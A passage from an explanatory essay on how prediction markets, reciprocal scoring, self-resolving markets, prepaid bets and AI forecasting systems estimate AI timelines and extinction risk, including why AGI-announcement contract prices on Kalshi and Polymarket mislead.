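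A last group of markets pays out on what experts say. The largest, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, had 49 traders in May 2026. It gave a 69% chance that the median answer in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI would be above 5%. This market can pay out soon and without a catastrophe, but the median in question was about 5% in 2022. People like round numbers, so many respondents may answer exactly 5%, and a few answers could then decide the market. In *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, the creator promises to ask experts in 2100 what risk it would have been right to assign in 2023. The price was 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders. The poll can happen only if humanity survives, and 77 years without a catastrophe may well persuade the experts that the risk was small.

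## AI contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi

Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, risk real money rather than the play money used on Manifold, so a careless bet can lose them money and a wrong price should attract people who want to profit from correcting it. Kalshi operates in the United States, while Polymarket developed offshore and runs on a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Billions of dollars change hands on the two sites every month, though sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, according to a survey in the magazine Asterisk (2026).

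Several of their AI contracts are bets on whether a company will announce by a given date that it has achieved AGI. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that prices on both platforms implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would do so in 2026. The later prices in the table come from *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*, two pages where the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare lists Kalshi's contracts.

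| Contract | Date of price | Price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | April 2026 | 15% |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | April 2026 | 26% |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | April 2026 | 44% |
| Any company announces AGI before 2029 | June 2026 | 64% |
| Any company announces AGI before 2030 | June 2026 | 71% |
| Any company announces AGI before 2031 | June 2026 | 73% |

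In the month when Kalshi gave 64% for the end of 2028, Metaculus gave only a 25% chance of general AI by March 2029. Some oddities in the Kalshi prices come from how money works in these markets, but the contracts' wording probably matters more.

### Reading a probability off the order book

On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade with one another through an order book, a public list of the prices at which they offer to buy and sell, whereas on Manifold an automated market maker quotes a price to anyone. Someone who bids 60 cents for "yes" is also offering to sell "no" at 40 cents, because the two payments add up to the dollar that the winner collects. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the spread. Kalshi uses the last trade as its price, while Polymarket uses the midpoint of the spread.

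In a thin market the midpoint can be quite arbitrary. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 7% chance of a value between $2.00 and $2.25 trillion. The highest bid for "yes" was 3.2 cents and the lowest asking price was 11.1 cents, and the 7% was the midpoint between them. If one person had offered to sell "yes" at 5 cents, the published probability would have dropped to about 4%, even if nobody traded. Even the favourite, a value between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion, had a spread of 5.6 points around its 66%. Traders had bet about $320,000 on the whole set of outcomes.

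### The cost of locked-up money

Sceptics on these sites face the same problem as sceptics on Manifold, whose money is stuck until the market resolves. Suppose the event is certain not to happen. At a "yes" price of $\pi$, a "no" contract costs $1-\pi$ and pays $1 after *T* years, while the same sum in cash grows at an annual rate *r*. Buying "no" beats cash only if

$$\pi>1-(1+r)^{-T}.$$

If cash earns 4% a year, buying "no" on an event that is certain not to happen earns more than holding cash only if the "yes" price is above 3.8% for a one-year market, 7.5% for a two-year market and 14.5% for a four-year market.

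Polymarket's contracts on the return of Jesus Christ come close to isolating this effect, because hardly any traders there seem to expect him to return. According to Accrue's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?*, the 2026 contract pays out if a consensus of credible sources confirms that the Second Coming occurred by 31 December. Neyman's *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (2025) reported that the previous year's contract reached 5% and then steadied at 3% within three days of opening. Later, with the price at 2.9%, Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return* calculated that a trader would have to bet $971,000 on "no" to make $29,000. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reported that people had bet $3.3 million on the question over the year.

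This explains why nobody pushed the price to zero, but not why anybody bought "yes". A friend of Neyman's who trades on the site gave him a plausible explanation. Some buyers of "yes" expect that holders of "no" will want their cash back later in the year to bet on something more exciting, and will pay a premium to get out. This trade had worked in the 2024 election. In late October, Polymarket prices implied that Kamala Harris had about a 0.3% chance of winning safe Republican states such as Kentucky. On election day the figure rose to about 1.5%, because traders were selling their safe positions to raise money for other bets. Anyone who had bought at 0.3 cents could then sell for about five times as much, even though Harris was no more likely to win those states than before.

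A commenter on the essay pointed to a second source of demand. Polymarket pays traders to leave orders in the book, and to qualify when the price is below 10 cents, they must post orders on both sides. A trader can therefore earn rewards by bidding for an outcome they consider impossible.

More trading does not remove the problem. By 3 May 2026, according to Orrery's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* (2026), traders had exchanged $61 million on the new contract, and its spread was only a tenth of a cent. The price was 2%, down from about 3.1% a day earlier. At 98 cents, "no" returned about 3.1% a year, less than cash did. The market was highly active, yet its probability was clearly wrong and had fallen by a third in one day, presumably without any relevant news. A one-point move in the price of an unlikely AI event could also reflect no new information.

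### Why prices drift towards 50%

The same cost affects uncertain events. Betting against an unlikely event ties up more money than betting on it, which raises the price, as the economist Werner Antweiler showed in a 2012 model that Maresca summarizes. If "yes" costs 20 cents and "no" costs 80, a trader who thinks the probability is 22% expects to make 2 cents on 20, a return of 10%, while a trader who thinks it is 18% expects to make 2 cents on 80, a return of 2.5%. If cash earns 4% over the year, only the first trader bets. When "yes" costs more than 50 cents, "no" is the cheaper side, so the same effect lowers the price.

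Page and Clemen (2013) emphasised the traders who stay out of the market altogether. In a simple version of their argument, a risk-neutral trader puts the event's probability at *q* and values a dollar that arrives in *T* years at $D=(1+r)^{-T}$ today. This trader buys "yes" only if the price is below $Dq$ and "no" only if it is above $1-D(1-q)$. At any price in between, the trader holds cash.

For a four-year market and a 4% return on cash, *D* is 0.855. A trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance stays out while the price is between 42.7% and 57.3%. A trader who thinks it has a 1% chance stays out while the price is between 0.9% and 15.4%. Both ranges are 14.5 points wide, but the second lies almost entirely above the trader's own estimate. A few enthusiasts can therefore hold the price of an unlikely event too high, as on Manifold.

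Their evidence is the study of Intrade transactions mentioned in the first section, which covered 1,787 markets and found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points at prices of 20 and 80 cents with more than 100 days to run. Prices were fairly accurate closer to the end of a market. When Maresca extended their formula to two years and true probabilities of 5% and 95%, it gave implausible errors of more than 30 points. People also know less about distant events, so part of the apparent bias in observational data may be reasonable uncertainty.

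### Interest on positions

The obvious fix is to pay traders interest while their money is tied up. Kalshi started doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. By early 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% a year and Polymarket 4%. Both pay interest on a position's current market value, so someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 cents earns interest on $250, not on the $500 they spent.

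Maresca simulated the policy because, when he wrote in February 2026, no market longer than about a year and a half had both opened and resolved under the new rules. Each simulated market had ten traders, all copies of the language model GPT-5.2, who each had $10,000 and instructions to tolerate high or medium risk. The event had a true probability of 5% or 95%, and each trader saw the results of 200 random draws at that probability. After ten rounds of trading, the traders invested their remaining cash in a safe asset earning 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%. Maresca ran 100 markets for each combination of horizon (four days or two years) and interest (with or without).

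| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Final gap between best bid and best offer | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer horizon added 0.72 points to the average error, and interest removed 83% of that increase. The model traders' probability estimates differed from the price, but they didn't trade to correct it, as the theory predicts. However, an extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted an error of about 6 points, so the effect was roughly a tenth as large as expected. Maresca concludes that the literature may have overstated the bias, and that interest helps mainly by attracting traders, which also makes a market harder to manipulate.

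The increase in participation is large and probably carries over to real markets. The finding that the bias is small is less convincing. All ten traders had good information and wanted only to increase their wealth, so nobody bought long shots for fun, out of conviction or in the hope that others would soon need cash. If nobody pushes the price up, sceptics' unwillingness to push it down matters little. Maresca also dropped low-risk traders after pilot runs in which they rarely entered the market, although real sceptics may behave much like them. Two years is short for a question about AGI, and a true probability of 5% is high for one about catastrophe. Language models may also trade differently from people.

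The OpenAI contract that stood at 44% in April 2026 shows what interest can do. It had about 3.7 years to run. Without interest, anyone who put the probability between 35% and 51% did better by keeping their money in cash at 4%. With Kalshi's 3.25%, that range shrinks to between roughly 42% and 45%, so the price says far more about what traders believe. However, someone whose alternative is shares with an expected return of 10% would still stay out with any belief from about 29% to 56%. (These ranges assume that traders hold the contract until the end of 2029. If OpenAI makes an announcement earlier, buyers of "yes" presumably get their money sooner.)

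### Long-shot bias in the trading records

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) looks for long-shot bias directly in 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. It calculates what each purchase would have returned if held until the market resolved. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. At a price of 5 cents, a 19.3% loss would mean that the event happens about 4% of the time, not the 5% the price implies.

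The result depends heavily on how one pools the purchases. Polymarket groups related contracts into events, such as the contracts on all the candidates in one election. The first figure counts every dollar equally, so it mostly reflects the few events on which people spent the most, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero. Counting every contract equally reduces the loss to 6.3 cents per dollar. When every event counts equally, purchases below 10 cents gained 4.1 cents per dollar. Long shots did worst in events with many contracts, and those events get more weight when every contract counts equally.

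The record on AI is inconclusive. Long shots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency under both main calculations, but in the technology category, which accounted for 1.1% of spending, the result depended on the weighting. The return figures also cover only markets that had resolved by March 2026, so they cannot include a contract on whether AGI will arrive before 2030.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found evidence that locked-up money does not fully explain the losses on long shots. In some events, traders can use the same collateral for several outcomes when only one of them can happen. Betting against a long shot then ties up less cash, but losses on long shots were no smaller in these events. They also cite Bürgi and colleagues, who found a long-shot bias on Kalshi that differed between traders who post offers and those who accept them.

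*Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examined bets on each day's maximum temperature. Long shots were too expensive mainly when the day was still some way off, which fits the theory, but a daily market ties up money too briefly for interest to matter much. In the last 1 to 12 hours, favourites were too expensive instead, by nearly ten times as much. Subtracting a standard amount for long-shot bias is therefore a poor way to correct an AI price, because the size and even the direction of the error vary with the subject and the time left.

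### Contracts on what a company says

One Kalshi contract pays out if any public or private company officially announces, before the deadline, that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" do not count. Kalshi's OpenAI contract pays out if OpenAI announces that it has "attained AGI", and Kalshi relies on OpenAI for verification. Polymarket's 2024 contract on OpenAI, listed in Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, required an announcement by OpenAI or an official representative that OpenAI had created AGI. It drew $907,000 in trades.

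All of these contracts depend on whether a company announces AGI. A company could build AGI without announcing it, or announce it without having built it. For the contract on any company, mistaken or false announcements probably matter more, because an announcement by a start-up that wants attention counts as much as one by OpenAI. If the Metaculus forecast is right that general AI has about a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and some company would certainly announce it, then Kalshi's 64% can be right only if there is a 52% chance that a company announces AGI even if it does not arrive. That is not outlandish, given how many AI companies there are.

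The cost of locked-up money can't explain the gap between Metaculus's 25% and Kalshi's 64%, because it pulls prices towards 50% but not past it. Differences between the two crowds may explain part of the gap. But the definitions also differ greatly. Metaculus requires one system to pass four tests, including assembling a model car, while Kalshi requires only a statement from a company. Quoting the 64% as the market's probability of AGI is therefore wrong.

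The people who decide whether to announce AGI can also know about the bets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how traders bet on which words would come up during an earnings call at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. At the end of the call, the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, read out the remaining words. He later described this as trolling, and the market was worth only about $50,000. Announcing AGI would have much greater consequences for a company, so executives are unlikely to do it just to settle a bet. But they would choose the timing for commercial and legal reasons, and employees could learn of it in advance. The Information reported that companies were already trying to stop staff from betting with confidential information. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for readers, because it makes prices more accurate. Here, it would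 make prices more accurate about the announcement, but not necessarily about AGI itself.

Disputes are hard to avoid even when a contract uses simple words. On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event meets the rules. On Polymarket, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on disputed cases, and voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners. In 2025, traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that some news organisations called a suit and others did not, and the voters changed sides several times before settling on "no". "AGI" is a much vaguer word than "suit". If an executive had remarked in an interview that, by their own definition, the company already had AGI, traders could have disputed whether that counted under the wording of Polymarket's 2024 contract. The price of a contract on an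 AGI announcement therefore partly reflects how traders expect the platform to rule.

Media reports often leave out a contract's wording. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted a 6% chance of the AI bubble bursting by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) restated this as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds", without mentioning what would count as bursting. With 82 days left, the cost of locked-up money could explain at most about 0.9 of the six percentage points. The rest could reflect a real risk, demand for long shots or a definition of bursting that few readers saw.

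### Which company has the best model

Contracts on the leading AI model resolve within weeks or months. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that in mid-October 2026, Polymarket gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at month's end, Anthropic 23%, and OpenAI less than 1%. Meta had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after releasing a new family of models. With 18 days to go, interest on cash could account for only about 0.2 percentage points of any of these prices.

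According to Astral Codex Ten, these contracts usually resolve by position on the LMArena leaderboard, where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard usually, but not always, matches the common view of which model is best. OpenAI's price below 1% was therefore mostly a forecast of votes, and is weak evidence about which company had the most capable system for research or programming.

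Kalshi has a similar contract on coding, which 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes. It pays out on the company whose model has the highest coding average on the website LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. In late August, Anthropic's model led with 85.99 points, about two more than OpenAI's best, and the price for Anthropic was close to 60 cents. A panel of eight experts gave a median of only 35% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI, largely because they thought a new OpenAI coding model could change the ranking.

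Kalshi listed nine companies, and all nine contracts pay nothing if another company wins. The panel put that chance at 9.5%. Abacus.AI, which had no contract, already had a model in fifth place, so this was a real possibility. If the panel was right, the nine fair prices add up to 90.5 cents. Rescaling them to 100%, as people often do with a list of outcomes, inflates every company's chance by about a tenth. The problem can be much worse. Astral Codex Ten pointed out in January 2026 that Polymarket's version for June did not list Google.

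### Where the money goes

These distortions would matter less if more informed traders took part, but Asterisk's survey found little trading on AI. Its author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, classified the markets on both platforms from January 2024 to early March 2026. He counted 2,821 that help to monitor risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures. These had a total volume of $3.8 billion and a median of $82,000, and geopolitics was the largest subject. For AI he found some dozens of markets with a total volume of $25 million, less than half of what traders exchanged on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2026. Most of the AI markets were on which company would have the top model by a given date.

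Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, Asterisk found that prices were more accurate where people had traded more. It found no statistically significant relationship among shorter markets, possibly because the busiest markets attract less informed traders or a few people who bet large sums. The result for longer markets is encouraging for AGI contracts, although heavily traded questions may also be the ones with more public information.

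Small markets on serious subjects have a poor record. In 2021, Kalshi ran weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which averaged about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them implied a 3% chance of more than 35,000 cases in Germany, and it resolved "yes".

The author thinks current AI markets aren't good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or a policy, because they cover very short periods and often rely on public votes. He runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in finding fault with markets, but the platforms' listings fit his complaint. Astral Codex Ten would like prices on whether current methods will lead to AGI and whether AI will turn out misaligned. Those questions take years to resolve, and nobody has written a rule that platform staff or voters could easily apply to settle them.

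## Scoring forecasts that can never be checked

A prediction market cannot pay people who correctly bet on human extinction, and the organisers of the 2022 tournament could not wait until 2100 to award prizes. For questions about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other forecasters' answers instead of the events themselves. The scoring method matters for the pooled forecast because no aggregation rule can recover beliefs that people had a reason to hide.

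In the original form of reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two groups that do not communicate. Everyone answers the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The organisers calculate each group's median and pay people more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. They can do this within days.

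According to Hadshar, the tournament changed the procedure by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Only the predictions about other people determined the score. Participants could win without misstating their beliefs, but they earned nothing directly for making careful personal forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on. But they could also agree on a different answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes three forecasters who win a prize only if their answers match. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious work. If all three answer 0, they all win, and none of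 them gains by working harder. The lazy answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious work, and if everyone who does it reaches the same answer. The second condition fails for AI extinction, since the tournament's participants still disagreed widely after months of debate.

### The experiment behind the method

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after removing those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Each person gave a central estimate and a range for ten quantities on 30 June, such as the oil price, COVID-19 cases in New York and the temperature in Sydney.

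The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes based on how close their forecasts came to the outcomes, and the second based on how close their forecasts came to those of a superforecaster panel. The third entered a lottery for the same prizes. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better.

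| Group | People | Central estimate | Whole range | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The two scored groups' central estimates were indistinguishable in accuracy, and both groups beat the lottery group. The group scored against outcomes did slightly better on whole ranges, but this may be because it gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions. The measure used for ranges adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each point of the range, so it favours narrow ranges even when they are overconfident.

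The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring, at least when honesty is easy. Participants read in the instructions that superforecasters are very accurate, and that being accurate was therefore the best way to match them. Few participants probably had reason to think superforecasters held odd views about oil prices. On AI risk, by contrast, people have strong opinions about which groups are biased and in which direction.

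In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of deaths were too low. In August 2020 the median forecast was 280,000 deaths for that year and about 110,000 for 2021. Reported deaths were almost 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

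### When honest reporting pays

Honest reporting is the best strategy if each person expects the other group's median to equal their own best estimate of the truth. Karger and colleagues derive this in a model where everyone receives an unbiased private clue and nobody starts with any idea of the likely answer. The result changes if everyone has also read the same number.

Suppose a briefing puts the risk of extinction at 5%, and an honest forecaster should give equal weight to the briefing and to her own evidence. If her evidence points to 1%, she believes 3%, and 3% is also her best guess about what other people's evidence shows. They have read the briefing too, so if they report honestly, she should expect their median to be 4%, halfway between 3% and 5%. If she is scored on how close she comes to that median, her best answer is 4%. If the others reason the same way, she should expect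 a median of 4.5%, then 4.75%, and so on until everybody answers 5%. The answers then contain none of the private evidence, but everyone gets a perfect score because all the answers match.

People who also care about being right don't go all the way to the briefing's number. Let $\lambda$ be the weight that an honest person gives to their own evidence, and let $a$ be the importance they attach to the truth, as a share of the importance they attach to the truth and the prize together. Adding a shared starting point to the same model gives a weight on private evidence of

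$$w=\frac{a\lambda}{1-(1-a)\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda$ at one half, a forecaster who cares equally about the truth and the prize gives her own evidence a weight of one third and reports 3.7%. If she cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, she reports 4.6%. A bigger prize may lead forecasters to put in more effort, as Karger and colleagues argue, but it also pulls their answers towards the evidence everyone has read.

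The COVID-19 study suggests that this distortion can be modest. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average. The most common reason was that they used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even where they thought it was wrong.

### Why good predictors of people gave lower risks

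In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. Hadshar compares the fifth of each group that predicted others' forecasts best with the whole group. For extinction from AI by 2100, the top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts the figures were 0.24% and 3%, although the top fifth of experts was only five people. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, the published medians are several times too high.

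But sceptics had an advantage that required no skill. Suppose two people know nothing about the other participants and assume everyone agrees with them. One forecasts 0.3% and the other 20%. The first misses the superforecasters' median by 0.08 percentage points and the experts' median by 2.7, while the second misses them by about 20 and 17. The first person scores far better only because most participants gave low forecasts. If the organisers had recruited mainly people alarmed about AI, the same scoring would have favoured high forecasts.

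In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. This shows that the believers misjudged the others' opinions, but they could still be right about AI.

Superforecasters also had better reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may simply know one another's thinking, since they are a small community that often discusses forecasts. Despite their higher reciprocal scores, the Forecasting Research Institute found them only about as accurate as experts on the questions that have resolved.

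*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended caution about such scores before the tournament began. It calls them a "silver standard" that should be trusted only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict measurable outcomes. There is some evidence that they do this over short periods, but none yet for forecasts about 2100.

### Did the briefing material anchor the experts?

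The tournament's briefing material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One critic argued that the experts' median was 3% because they were reluctant to stray far from 5%. In the critic's view, the superforecasters gave lower numbers because they were better at resisting this anchoring and noticed that most of the estimates came from the effective altruism movement.

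A participant who had put the risk at 22% thought the list might have lowered forecasts. He suspected that people treated 10% as the view of the most extreme pessimists and did not want to exceed it. Another thought the forecasts resembled earlier surveys mainly because similar people had answered both, though he noticed that about an eighth of his team had copied the structure of one published estimate and put in their own numbers.

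The experts' answers are some evidence against strong anchoring. Strongly anchored experts should have clustered around 5%, but the five with the best reciprocal scores had a median of 0.24%. Weaker anchoring among the others could still have shifted the median of the whole group. Giving the list to only a random half of the participants would have measured the effect.

The public survey whose median fell sharply when the question was reworded raises the same issue, because the new version changed both the answer format and the examples. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results guessed that the examples of very unlikely events mattered more than the switch from percentages to odds. A critic guessed the opposite. A survey that varied the two separately would settle this and be cheap to run.

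Reciprocal scoring makes such anchors more important. Someone who has to guess what a group of strangers will say about extinction has little other information, so a list of published estimates is an obvious place to start.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that needs no outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and state a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last trader's report, *r*, then stands in for the outcome, so a YES share pays *r* dollars instead of $1 or nothing. With liquidity *b*, a trader who moved the price from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ earns

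$$b\left[r\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-\pi_1}{1-\pi_0}\right].$$

This is Hanson's market scoring rule, with the last reported probability used in place of the actual outcome. If *b* is 100 and a trader raises the price from 1% to 5%, they earn 9.1 if the last reported probability is 8% and lose 2.5 if it is 1%. Payment can come within weeks, so sceptics don't have to lock up their money for decades, and believers can collect while they are alive.

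The last trader's report is a sensible substitute for the truth because that trader has seen all the other reports. Earlier traders could try to mislead the last one, so the market pays a flat fee to the last *k* traders, because too little evidence arrives after them to dilute their influence. The market closes at random, so these traders don't know they are among the last *k* when they report and still have a reason to be honest. If the organisers want an average of 100 scored traders and set *k* at 45, the market closes after each report with a probability of 1 in 145, and each trader has a 27% chance of receiving only the flat fee.

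Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if *k* is large enough, which means that nobody can expect to gain by misreporting as long as everyone else reports honestly. The effect of a false report on the expected final forecast is at most

$$\frac14\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)(1-\delta)^k,$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest probability of any clue a trader might receive, and $\delta$ measures how well each clue separates a true answer from a false one. If each trader has a yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, 45 later traders are enough to keep the effect below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, the formula requires 461. One point is too coarse for a risk of around 1%, and keeping the effect below a tenth of a point takes 71 or 919 traders. Manifold's largest market on expert opinion about extinction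 had 49.

The theorem also assumes that traders are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same prior, and hold evidence that is independent given the true answer. People who forecast AI risk have read the same reports and disagree about the prior. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% expects the next hundred traders to believe 10% and ignore her view. Her most profitable report is then close to 10%, and the price reflects what traders expect others to believe, as it does in Yudkowsky's market that cancels all bets in 2027.

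Other equilibria exist. In one, everyone repeats the same number regardless of their evidence, but they earn nothing because the market pays only for improving on the previous report. The paper contains no experiment, and Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

### Bets paid in advance

A bet paid in advance does not depend on guesses about other people's beliefs. The sceptic hands over money today, and the person who expects extinction repays a larger sum on an agreed date if humanity still exists. The believer can spend the money while it is still useful. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 on such terms. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

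If the borrower receives 1 now and repays *F* after *T* years, and could otherwise borrow at an annual interest rate *r* above inflation, the deal is profitable for him on average when his probability of extinction *q* satisfies

$$q>1-\frac{(1+r)^T}{F}.$$

With *F* = 2 and *T* = 13, the threshold is 50% if he could borrow at a real interest rate of 0%, 35% at 2%, 17% at 4% and 6% at 5%. Above about 5.5%, the bet is profitable whatever he believes about AI risk, so many people with credit card debt would gain from it.

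The lender's side is no clearer. If Caplan could earn 2% above inflation elsewhere, the bet is worth taking if he thinks the chance of repayment is more than 65%. His acceptance then shows only that he put the chance of extinction or default below 35%. A lender who sees a 20% chance of default and no chance of extinction would ask for the same terms as one who sees a 20% chance of extinction and no chance of default.

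A borrower who expects the world to end before 2030 also has little reason to save the $200 he would owe that year. The lender could demand collateral, but then the borrower would have to lock up more money than he received. Public figures betting $100 are less likely to default because their reputations are at stake, but for the same reason either might accept bad terms to make a point. At best, each bet puts a bound on two people's beliefs, so a group forecast would need many bets on comparable terms.

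### AI questions since 2025

In 2025 and 2026, forecasting projects mostly dealt with hard-to-check AI questions by treating a later opinion as the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel does this for the arrival of AGI, and Manifold does it in its market on the next survey of AI researchers. The people who settle these questions will know more than the people forecasting them, and self-resolving markets use the last trader to settle a question for the same reason. No one seems to have tested self-resolving markets on AI extinction yet.

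The expert panel could test reciprocal scoring with little extra work. Its members already forecast benchmark scores that become known within months, and they could also predict one another's medians. Karger and colleagues proposed a similar way of pairing questions in 2022, called "shadowing". The test would show whether the people who best predict their colleagues' forecasts also best predict AI progress. In 2022 most forecasters underestimated that progress, so anyone who predicted the median well predicted a number that was too low.

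## Pooling AI forecasters

The crowds in the cases so far were made up of people, who are slow to answer and expensive to recruit. AI systems can now do the same work in minutes. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes the usual design, in which a program guides a general model such as Claude or ChatGPT through a long research process with search tools and helper agents. He asked one such system, from FutureSearch, for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave 7%. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

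Agreement like this is reassuring only if the forecasters reached it independently. Two AI systems may have learned from the same text and found the same web pages, in which case the second forecast adds little to the first.

### Averaging many runs of one model

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may give 20% on one run and 30% on the next. Developers therefore run it several times on each question and pool the answers. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, pooling ten runs improved the Brier score on questions from the benchmark ForecastBench from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median. The choice between mean and median hardly matters here, because runs of one model usually lie close together.

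If runs scatter independently around the model's average answer with variance *v*, the mean of *k* runs has an expected Brier score of

$$B_\infty+\frac{v}{k},$$

where $B_\infty$ is the score that endless runs would reach. The improvement of 0.0042 from one run to ten implies that *v* is about 0.0047, a typical scatter of 7 percentage points, and that $B_\infty$ is about 0.1135. Five runs therefore capture 80% of the possible gain and ten capture 90%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found a larger gain with GPT-5.1, whose score fell from 0.152 to 0.142 over ten runs, but the same arithmetic applies.

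Further gains have to come from something other than averaging. In *AIA Forecaster*, an extra model looked for disagreements among the ten runs and searched the web to settle them, which lowered the score to 0.1125. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to reconcile forecasts on related questions, such as the chances that a candidate wins by at least 1% and by at least 5%. It improved on a single run by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when, like a pooling formula, it did not have the reasoning behind the forecasts.

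### The parity claim

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the design of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. Every two weeks, forecasters get 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a RAND forecasting platform, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices and inflation rates. On the tournament leaderboard, developers may use any method, including search and pools of models.

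The superforecasters answered questions once, in July 2024, and current systems have answered different ones, so the benchmark adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the questions. For market questions, it measures difficulty by how inaccurate the market price was.

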